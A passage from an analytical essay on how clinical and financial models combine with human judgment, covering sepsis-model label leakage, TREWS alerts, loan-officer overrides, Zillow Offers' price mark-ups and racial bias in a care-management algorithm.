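After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the aid. The departments also handled 9.6 percent more visits without extra staff or space. This is decent evidence that the aid didn't slow the departments down overall.

The 19-minute figure is much weaker evidence about urgent patients because it comes from a single median for everyone, measured over the whole stay and not just the wait for treatment. Moving many patients from level 3 to a fast track could shorten that median even if a patient with sepsis waited exactly as long as before. Visits rose, but the number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, at about 22,700 in each period. The additional patients may have been mostly mild cases, or the aid may have moved a few urgent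 patients down a level. To find out, one would have to compare ratings and waits in the two periods for patients who later needed critical care.

At the first department to adopt the aid, the "before" period used for comparison began in November 2020, during the worst winter of the Covid pandemic, so some of the later rise in visits may have been patients coming back. Three of the eight people who wrote the evaluation, including Levin, work for the diagnostics company Danaher, so an independent study would be useful.

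Nobody assigned nurses at random to agree with the aid, so the comparison between them may still mislead even though both groups worked in the same period. In an invented example, nurses agree with the aid on 90 percent of clear cases, which wait 20 minutes, and on 50 percent of ambiguous cases, which wait 60 minutes. Clear cases make up 80 percent of one nurse's shift and 40 percent of another's.

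| | Clear cases | Agreement with the aid | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 80% | 82% | 28 minutes |
| Second nurse | 40% | 66% | 44 minutes |

The nurse who agrees with the aid more often has patients who wait 16 minutes less, even though both nurses would treat any given patient identically. Differences in skill could create a similarly misleading pattern. If the aid is usually right, good nurses will often agree with it because they are usually right too, and their patients would have done better than other nurses' patients even without the aid.

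A randomised test would show nurses the recommendation on some shifts and hide it on others. That would measure the aid's overall effect, including the mistakes it prevents, but it wouldn't identify the patients whose nurse had the right triage level in mind and then abandoned it.

### How a sepsis model borrows suspicion

Researchers have studied sepsis models more than most hospital AI, and the best-known one depended heavily on the clinicians it was supposed to warn. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Early outside results were poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* cites research on admitted patients in which the model's alerts caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and only 12 percent of alerts were correct.

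Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at when the model was right. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital issued an alert for scores of 6 or above. The researchers first used every score up to discharge. They then dropped scores from after the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally those from after clinicians placed any order suggesting they suspected it.

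They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
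| Only before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of correct alerts is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave clinicians no useful information. Part of the fall may be because the record holds little information early in a stay, but clinicians' orders are the more interesting explanation.

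Suppose a nurse notices that a patient is newly confused and breathing fast, and tells a physician. The physician suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up when tissues lack oxygen. Both orders go into the electronic record. Patients with such orders had sepsis unusually often in the records used to build the model, so this patient's score rises. The higher score triggers an alert to the same nurse and physician whose suspicion led to the orders.

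Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* points out that the presence of some tests in the record is associated with illness even without their results, since clinicians order them only when they are already worried. In the Michigan data, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the sepsis criteria were met in 85 percent of sepsis cases, and the first was usually a lactate test.

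University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) says the tool may be relying on what doctors already suspect. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson disagreed with the implication, saying that other organisations had studied the same model in use, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patients. They could both be right, because an alert that arrives after a physician has ordered tests is no use as an early warning but could still remind a busy team to start antibiotics.

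A score that partly reflects clinicians' own suspicion creates two problems for a hospital that gives it a lot of weight. A physician who suspects sepsis and then sees a high score may treat it as independent confirmation and count the same evidence twice. A falsely reassuring low score could be worse. If a nurse sees a low score and decides not to call the physician, nobody orders the tests, and the score stays low partly for that reason. Kamran and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, but their results make it plausible. Using clinicians' suspicion isn't always a fault, since the CONCERN early warning system deliberately uses nurses' charting as a sign of worry.

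### The second Epic model

These findings are about the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on data from their own past patients. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

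| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version performed better at every site. It also depends much less on clinicians' suspicion, since its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the patients it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. If staff acted on those warnings, heavier reliance on the model could lead to earlier treatment for many patients.

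The hospitals were using the new model's alerts during the study, so some clinicians may have ordered tests because of them, which would make the model look more accurate. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham and found an AUROC of 0.89 under the definition the model was trained on. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75, so version 2 may still rely a little on clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. Excluding scores recorded after culture or antibiotic orders made no difference.

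In the same study, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients ill enough to be admitted from the emergency department, which is less encouraging for worried nurses. A nurse and a model are most likely to disagree about these patients. About two-thirds of all the patients went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Including them raises the overall AUROC because it is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle.

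Wong and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the absence of an alert should reassure clinicians. At a threshold that catches 60 percent of sepsis cases, 40 percent of patients with sepsis don't trigger an alert in time. Between 83 and 96 percent of patients without sepsis don't trigger one either. Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.42 to 0.48, so the absence of an alert cuts the odds of sepsis roughly in half. For an average patient, this leaves a risk of 1 to 3 percent, which is quite reassuring. But if a nurse has good reasons, independent of the score, to put the risk at 30 percent, the absence of an alert lowers it to about 15 to 17 percent, and the patient still needs a blood test.

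In the first hour there may be no reliable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores until a complete blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. Between 10 and 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. For them, the triage nurse's suspicion may be the only early warning, and treating a missing score as a low one would be dangerous.

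False alarms are also still a burden. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. At five minutes per check, that would take 1.75 to nearly 3 hours per case. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Staff may also start to ignore alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Nurses who ignore most alerts won't defer to the model over their own judgment, but they will also miss true alerts.

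### TREWS and the three-hour comparison

Staff were much more willing to respond to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes two years of use at five hospitals, where TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of them, and for 73 percent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. The system caught 82 percent of sepsis cases.

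Smith reports the best-known finding in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than other patients with sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours.

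Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert from the system. The comparison group consisted of patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed, confirmed after more than three hours, or never addressed, so it can't show what would have happened without TREWS. It therefore doesn't support the statement in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* that introducing TREWS reduced the time to antibiotics by 1.85 hours.

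The same belief, that the patient has sepsis, also leads physicians both to confirm an alert and to order antibiotics. Suppose one patient arrives with an infected wound, a high fever and low blood pressure, and the physician confirms the alert in ten minutes and orders antibiotics. Another patient is elderly and confused but has no fever, and the physician spends five hours ruling out a stroke before confirming sepsis. The second patient gets antibiotics much later even if the alert had no effect on how either patient was treated. The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how severely ill they were, which should remove some of this difference, but it is hard to adjust for how obvious a case looked to the physician at the bedside.

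If the TREWS comparison reflects cause and effect, it shows the harm of discounting the model. A clinician who dismissed an alert for a patient with sepsis wrongly overrode the model. That is a good reason to look promptly at alerts from an accurate system, but we can learn little from it about patients whose nurse was worried when no alert appeared.

Randomised trials give better evidence that alerts can speed treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews one with 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an early warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time between arrival and antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a second trial, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent, although the median time fell by only four minutes. These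 results count against any general claim that AI delays urgent care. But both trials compared an alert with no alert and measured the time to antibiotics in patients with sepsis, so their figures would not show any delay for other patients while staff dealt with false alarms.

### Has anyone measured the delay?

None of these studies measured treatment delays caused by discounting a nurse's judgment. The Ohio State experiment comes closest to showing false reassurance, but it measured students' concern about past cases. The sepsis validations can miss untreated cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If everyone trusted a low score and nobody ever treated the infection, they would have counted the score as correct.

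*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by a definition commonly used to train sepsis models. A model trained on that definition can therefore flag sepsis hours before the labeled onset and still be later than a clinician, so waiting for its alert could delay treatment. But the clinicians were reading short case descriptions, which make sepsis easier to spot than it is on a busy ward, and none of them had to wait for a model.

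Estimating the harm requires several more assumptions. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase and the delay causes it, then among 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 100 would otherwise die, a one-hour delay for everyone would add about four deaths. Applying this to discounted nurses would require three figures that are still missing: how often a nurse suspects sepsis while the score is low, how often the nurse is right, and how much sooner treatment would have started if someone had listened.

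A hospital could collect them by asking nurses to record any concern, with the time, before they see the score. When a nurse is worried but the score is low, the hospital could randomly assign the patient to an immediate physician visit or the usual process. The difference in time to treatment between the two groups would directly measure the delay. The trial would also show how many of the immediate visits were unnecessary and how long other patients waited during them.

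## What do loan officers and analysts add to a financial model?

Lenders can measure the value of human judgment more easily than hospitals can, because each loan eventually makes or loses a known sum of money. They have also taken part in randomised experiments of a kind that triage still lacks, and one of these produced results unfavourable to human underwriters.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriting with an algorithm in a randomised experiment on car lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. If both are relative changes, then for the same number of loans, the algorithm would earn $1,102 for every $1,000 the human underwriters earned, and have about 93 defaults for every 100 of theirs.

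People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, people did much worse, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. This is a concern for banks where software decides the clear cases and an underwriter decides the rest.

But applications can be difficult for different reasons. An applicant with six existing debts and an irregular income is difficult for a person because there is so much to combine, which an algorithm does easily. The carpenter with the court judgment is difficult for the algorithm because the decisive fact is missing from its data. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Liu at a small-business lender in China, where a machine learning model outperformed the loan officers. The officers used less of the recorded data, tended to combine it in simple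 linear ways, and gave more weight to whatever stood out. So an underwriter who only re-examines recorded data will probably make the decision worse.

Incentives also seem to explain part of the human underwriters' shortfall. The gap was wider at underwriting thresholds where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. According to Chen and colleagues, human underwriters had a reason to charge too little, because a low rate helps win the bid for a car loan. Some of the difference in profit may therefore reflect how lenders reward their staff, which a lender could change without replacing anyone. The experiment leaves open whether underwriters could improve on the algorithm's recommendation if they saw it.

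### A slider for trade credit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing this. They studied suppliers who give trade credit, which lets customers pay after the goods ship. The suppliers belonged to Credit2B, a network whose members report all their customers' balances and late payments every month. A neural network uses these and other data to score each customer from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to pay on time, and the score determines a recommended credit line.

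On 30 November 2018, a random half of 428 suppliers got a new slider on their screens. It was set at the recommended amount, and they could drag it left to lend less or right to lend more. The instructions were to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the model, and their loans differed from the recommended credit line by an average of 62 percent. But many needed the network's credit report to get a loan approved internally, and the slider changed the figure in that report. After the slider's release, departures from the model grew 18 percent more in the slider group than in the control group. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving more discretion to people who already had some.

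The slider group did not lend more in total. They raised a few customers' credit by a lot, cut many others' by a little, and on balance shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, over the next two months late payments fell 13 percent more in their portfolios than in the control group's. The average credit score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. The suppliers therefore probably knew something about their customers that the model did not capture.

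One example from Costello and colleagues is a comment on file that records a customer's promise to pay eventually, because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go". Such goodwill could affect whom a customer short of cash pays first, and it is unlikely to appear in a credit bureau's data.

The gains were concentrated in loans to companies that had no stock exchange listing and no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies, and for unlisted ones with a social media account, the slider made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that models now draw on much more than financial statements. Having an account may also simply indicate a larger business with more data of every kind. Either way, discretion helped with the customers the model probably had the least information about.

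Among customers who bought on credit from many suppliers, extra discretion made payments worse relative to the control group, and the average Experian score fell by 1.2 points more. Costello and colleagues think these suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business from rivals, and the slider group's orders did grow 68 percent more. A model that predicts only late payment can't account for that benefit. But the 68 percent figure is doubtful, because trade credit finances orders, so such a jump should have raised total lending, which didn't change. The order figures also come partly from customers' projections.

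The 13 percent figure may also be too high. The slider group had moved towards customers with unusually low scores in December, who would tend to recover a little by February whoever lent to them. The follow-up lasted only two months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes this much stronger evidence for human discretion than a comparison of lenders who chose different methods.

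### Disagreeing at the right time

An underwriter who can override a model still has to decide when to do so. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, which makes this one of the clearer cases of complementarity.

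In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu attributes the gain to a fairly small number of cases in which the algorithm was wrong and an evaluator corrected it. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right, and disagreeing with it too much made decisions worse.

Noticing that the algorithm's reasons didn't fit together, which Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, helped evaluators find the right cases to override. Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing the carpenter and lists a long record of punctual payments and low debt as its main factors. Those are reasons to lend, so something may have gone wrong, and the underwriter should take a closer look. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate but did not make them disagree much more often. General differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm reached decisions led to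 more disagreement without adding any value.

An evaluator can use this cue without knowing anything extra about the borrower. It is fairly easy to see that a short list of favourable factors doesn't match a refusal. The nursing students in the Ohio State experiment had a much harder task, judging whether a few highlighted vital signs justified a percentage, which may be why annotations did nothing to protect them from misleading predictions.

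The human corrections mainly reduced wrongful refusals, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. ASU News calls the decisions fairer, but a lower total doesn't show how the remaining refusals are distributed among groups of borrowers. The article's introduction also credits the gains to encouraging loan officers to question the algorithm, whereas Lu describes a narrower change, in which the researchers altered what the evaluators could see. A lender that only told its staff to be more sceptical might get more of the harmful kind of disagreement.

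### Twenty-four loan officers in Zhejiang

Chen and colleagues studied a year of loans at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016, and an AI model made them from 2021. Since mid-2023, officers have made the decisions with recommendations from the model. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so it could no longer cover a high risk by charging more. It also wanted to reach more small businesses for which soft information matters.

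The model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal. In either case, it also recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, makes the final decision, and writes down the reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. These are the averages:

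| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (estimated for the AI) | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The officers lent more money for longer at lower rates. On average, they raised profit by 0.209 percent of the amount lent, or 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000. That gain is tiny compared with the variation between loans, which had a standard deviation of about 6.2 percent. Officers lowered the profit on about 43 percent of loans, and their worst decisions cost more than their best ones gained.

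The average is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the AI's terms would have earned. In a worked example from the paper, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The client borrowed 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit, the client would have borrowed half as much and the company would have made 3,491 yuan. They credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount lent.

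But the AI's terms would have earned 6.98 percent on the money lent, compared with 5.93 percent on the officer's terms. If the company had lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar client on the AI's terms, it would have made 6,982 yuan in total, 1,049 more than on the officer's terms. The officer added value only if that 50,000 yuan would otherwise have earned much less.

In 61 percent of the approved loans, the AI had recommended refusal. Privacy rules stop the company from keeping data on rejected applicants, so the study can't measure what share of the AI's refusals officers overrode. They may have agreed with many others. The study also can't show whether these overrides were right. It assumes that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the average rate, with the same pattern of repayment.

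Still, very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, so the overrides were clearly not disastrous. But the company has strong ways to collect, since it may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to apply social pressure, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. A repaid loan could therefore still have been bad for the borrower.

### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

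Chen and colleagues were more interested in when officers help than in how much they help on average. They used the officers' written comments to identify soft information, and company records to identify conflicts of interest and likely fatigue. The table converts their main results into yuan per 100,000 lent and compares the officers' contribution on loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
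|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Officer is behind the department's usual pace that day | 41% | −700 |
| Employee handling the application is in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
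| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 18% | −480 |
| Officer approves the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −380 |
| Officer approves the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −230 |

The second row shows the carpenter's case. A lawsuit counts against an applicant in the data, but at this company the lawsuits usually concern disputes over payments, guarantees or contracts. An officer who hears that a lawsuit will end within two months can lend with more confidence. A son who is willing to help repay a parent's debt also reduces the risk, although the officer has to judge whether his promise is credible.

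Part of this apparent benefit may come from how the study measures profit. An officer who has already decided to lend more than the AI recommends needs to justify it and may write down more soft information to do so, and lending more raises the officer's measured contribution. When the researchers assumed that clients would borrow the same amount regardless of their limit, provided that amount was within the AI's limit, only two of the five measures of soft information remained statistically significant. All three measures of conflicting interests did, so the evidence that ties and targets do harm is stronger than the evidence that soft information helps.

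Officers contributed less when they shared a home province with the borrower, presumably because they were more lenient, although an officer who knew the borrower's community could in principle have an advantage. Approval targets are an even bigger problem because they affect so many loans. The company displays each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind on their targets made less profitable decisions.

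In remote areas, the problem is probably poor information. Officers are supposed to visit the employees who collect applications and check that they don't misrepresent borrowers. Distant offices probably get fewer visits, so the officer may be adjusting the AI's terms based on a misleading account of the borrower.

The largest loss was on borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. The company tags these applications on the officers' screens, so officers could know that the AI is better at judging them. Jansen and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that people are bad at judging complex loans whatever they think of the algorithm. An officer who trusted the AI but misjudged the combined debts would show the same pattern.

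The fatigue results are smaller and less robust, but they fit other evidence. Chen and colleagues cite research by Hirshleifer and others, who found that stock analysts' forecasts become less accurate as their workload builds through the day.

In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. Afterwards, soft information about family support and business prospects helped more, and ties to borrowers did less harm. But falling behind colleagues, second-guessing the AI and working while tired all did more harm. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the company also separated its loan and sales departments at about that time, so the new policy may not explain all the changes.

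### Analysts' forecasts as an input

The Zhejiang company's officers make the final decision. Chen and colleagues describe a study with the opposite arrangement, *From man vs. machine to man + machine* (2024), in which Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang built an AI stock analyst and compared it with human analysts. They then added the human analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs, and the AI produced the final forecast.

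The human forecasts helped more when a company's shares were hard to trade, when its assets were largely intangible, and when its earnings were volatile or it was at risk of financial distress. This resembles the trade credit result. When a company's main asset is an unfinished drug, its accounts show much less about that asset's value than they would for a factory, and an analyst who follows the company closely may know more.

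In Hu and Zhao's experiment, by contrast, language models followed analysts' stock ratings with no benefit. The results probably differ because the models use analysts' opinions differently. A forecasting model trained on years of forecasts and results can learn to correct for analysts' tendency to be too optimistic, and to give their forecasts more weight for some companies than for others. A language model that reads a single report with "bullish" at the top doesn't have that record of forecasts and results to draw on.

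### Zillow Offers

Loan officers override a model one borrower at a time, whereas managers at the American property website Zillow allegedly overrode one for thousands of houses at once.

In 2018 Zillow launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them. It relied on software to predict what each home was worth. The business collapsed in November 2021, and the headline of Parker and Putzier's (2021) *Wall Street Journal* article, *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, blamed a real-estate algorithm.

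Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow at first hired local estate agents to price the homes and compared their figures with the algorithm's. A team of property experts in Seattle then vetted the offers. Under its chief executive, Rich Barton, Zillow cut back these checks to save money and make offers faster. That gave less weight to human judgment, including that of local agents, who may know things that aren't in a database, such as which streets flood.

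But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the algorithm's first serious mistake was to offer too little. In early 2021, house prices rose faster than the algorithm predicted, so Zillow made more money per home than planned but bought too few homes. Zillow was also falling behind its main rival, Opendoor.

The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleges that managers then launched "Project Ketchup", a pun on "catch up", and added automatic mark-ups to the prices that the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts had produced. The complaint quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that one mark-up could add as much as 7 percent. Purchases rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third.

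One former Zillow analyst recalled pricing a home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000 in a field analysts could not change. By this account, the system marked up about 10 percent of offers at first and 90 percent by September. Analysts complained in a company chat channel, but the machine learning team insisted the amounts were correct. The former analyst also reviewed homes that had failed to sell, and always concluded that they would have sold at the price before the mark-up. The analyst may be right, but had a reason to blame the mark-up because Zillow judged analysts partly on the accuracy of their valuations.

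The former employees quoted in the complaint disagree about whether the mark-ups that overrode the analysts' judgment came from people or a model. One believed that the pricing team set them and said that Zillow left its algorithms alone, which would mean that managers overruled both the analysts and the algorithm. The former analyst thought that the mark-ups reflected the machine learning team's forecast of prices two or three months ahead, but could not give a specific basis for this. If the analyst is right, Zillow put a model's forecast ahead of the analysts' judgment.

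Press accounts also disagree. Fortune (2022) reports that the algorithm was predicting prices poorly in an overheated market, and that Zillow overpaid because it trusted the inflated estimates. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources said that bad data and faulty code were not to blame. According to The Real Deal (2021), Zillow's finance chief told stock analysts that the company had decided to buy homes faster, although its pricing model was failing to keep up. Managers' ambitions therefore probably mattered, whichever team calculated the mark-ups.

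A mark-up like this can override analysts' valuations without reducing the weight on their judgment. If the system adds $75,000 to whatever the analyst enters, an analyst who thinks a house is worth $800,000 has no way to stop Zillow from offering $875,000. But raising the valuation by $10,000 still raises the offer by $10,000, so the weight is one, and an audit that measured only the weight would find nothing wrong.

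In the OCC's terms, the mark-up resembles a policy override, because managers would have applied a general rule without new facts about each house. That can be reasonable when the whole market is rising and the model is slow to adjust. It is risky, though, because sellers know about their own houses. An owner with a leaking roof will accept an inflated offer, while one whose house is worth more than the offer will refuse. Inman cites an employee who said that Zillow was buying 74 percent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50 to 60 percent. Such a high rate was a sign that the offers were too generous.

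Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. Including homes it had agreed to buy, the write-down was as much as $569 million, or about $30,000 per home. KeyBanc analysts found that two-thirds of the Zillow listings they examined were priced below what the company had paid, with an average discount of 4.5 percent.

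One of the former employees estimated that the mark-ups averaged 7 to 8 percent across all markets. If so, they were larger than KeyBanc's average discount, and Zillow might have avoided most of these losses by paying what its analysts recommended. But it would also have bought far fewer homes, and some of the mark-up may have been a justified correction for rising prices. Slow renovations added to the losses. The typical time from purchase to sale rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. At the $225 a day that Inman reports, the extra 34 days would cost $7,650 per home.

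The investors alleged that Zillow's leaders misled them about how well the business was doing. According to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, a federal judge certified the case as a class action in August 2024 and later set a trial for September 2027. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the certification, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026.

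About three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the class action (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). It did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval when Zillow announced it on 28 October. If the judge approves it, no jury will hear the former employees' accounts. Even a trial might not have established who set the mark-ups, because the case was about what Zillow told its investors.

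## Does discounting human judgment amplify bias?

Profits and default rates measure how well a lender chooses borrowers overall, but not whether its mistakes fall mainly on one group. Feng and colleagues warn that undervaluing human judgment could amplify bias in finance. The warning is untested but plausible, because a model can be trained to predict the wrong outcome, have poor data on some people, and have no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A person with more information could correct those mistakes. But doctors and loan officers have biases too, and some evidence favours the software.

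### A score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to select patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

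The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It predicted costs well, since Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treated them.

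A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

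A doctor can see that a patient is sicker than the score suggests, so one might expect doctors to have corrected much of this. The researchers compared the patients who actually enrolled with those whom other rules would have selected:

| How the program fills its places | Share of Black patients |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
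| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Most predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Most predicted illness overall | 29.2% |

Choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have raised the Black share by 8.6 points over random choice. Actual enrolment raised it by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so some doctors may have wanted to do more. The system didn't prompt doctors about patients below the 55th percentile, so doctors' judgment had almost no influence on whether those patients were enrolled, however badly the score underrated them.

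Changing the label reduced the disparity far more than the doctors did. In the researchers' own tests, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk patients were Black when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its national data. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84 percent. So a proxy label can build in a disparity that doctors can notice, but these doctors did little to remove it.

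### Thin credit files

A model can also have the right target but too little information about some people. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit records of 50 million Americans to compare credit scores with later defaults. The scores were 7 to 9 percent less accurate, measured by AUROC, for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Using a separate model of mortgage lending, they estimated that the typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

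The main cause was "thin files", records that cover only a few loans or a few years. Training a separate model for each group barely helped, because a better formula cannot recover payments that nobody recorded. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people to whom lending already made economic sense.

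A single fixed weight on human judgment works poorly for errors that differ this much. In the car insurance example, the model's typical error was 2, the adjuster's was 3, and the best weight on the adjuster was 0.31. Suppose the same figures describe a credit model and an underwriter, except that the model's error is 2.2 times as large for some applicants. The underwriter is equally accurate for everyone, and the underwriter's errors are unrelated to the model's.

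| | Precise scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Model's typical error | 2 | 4.4 |
| Best weight on the underwriter | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Error variance at the best weight | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Error variance at a weight of 0.31 | 2.8 | 10.1 |

For applicants with noisy scores, a fixed weight of 0.31 gives a larger error variance than the underwriter's judgment alone, which has an error variance of 9. A lender that tuned the weight on applicants with full records would never notice this problem.

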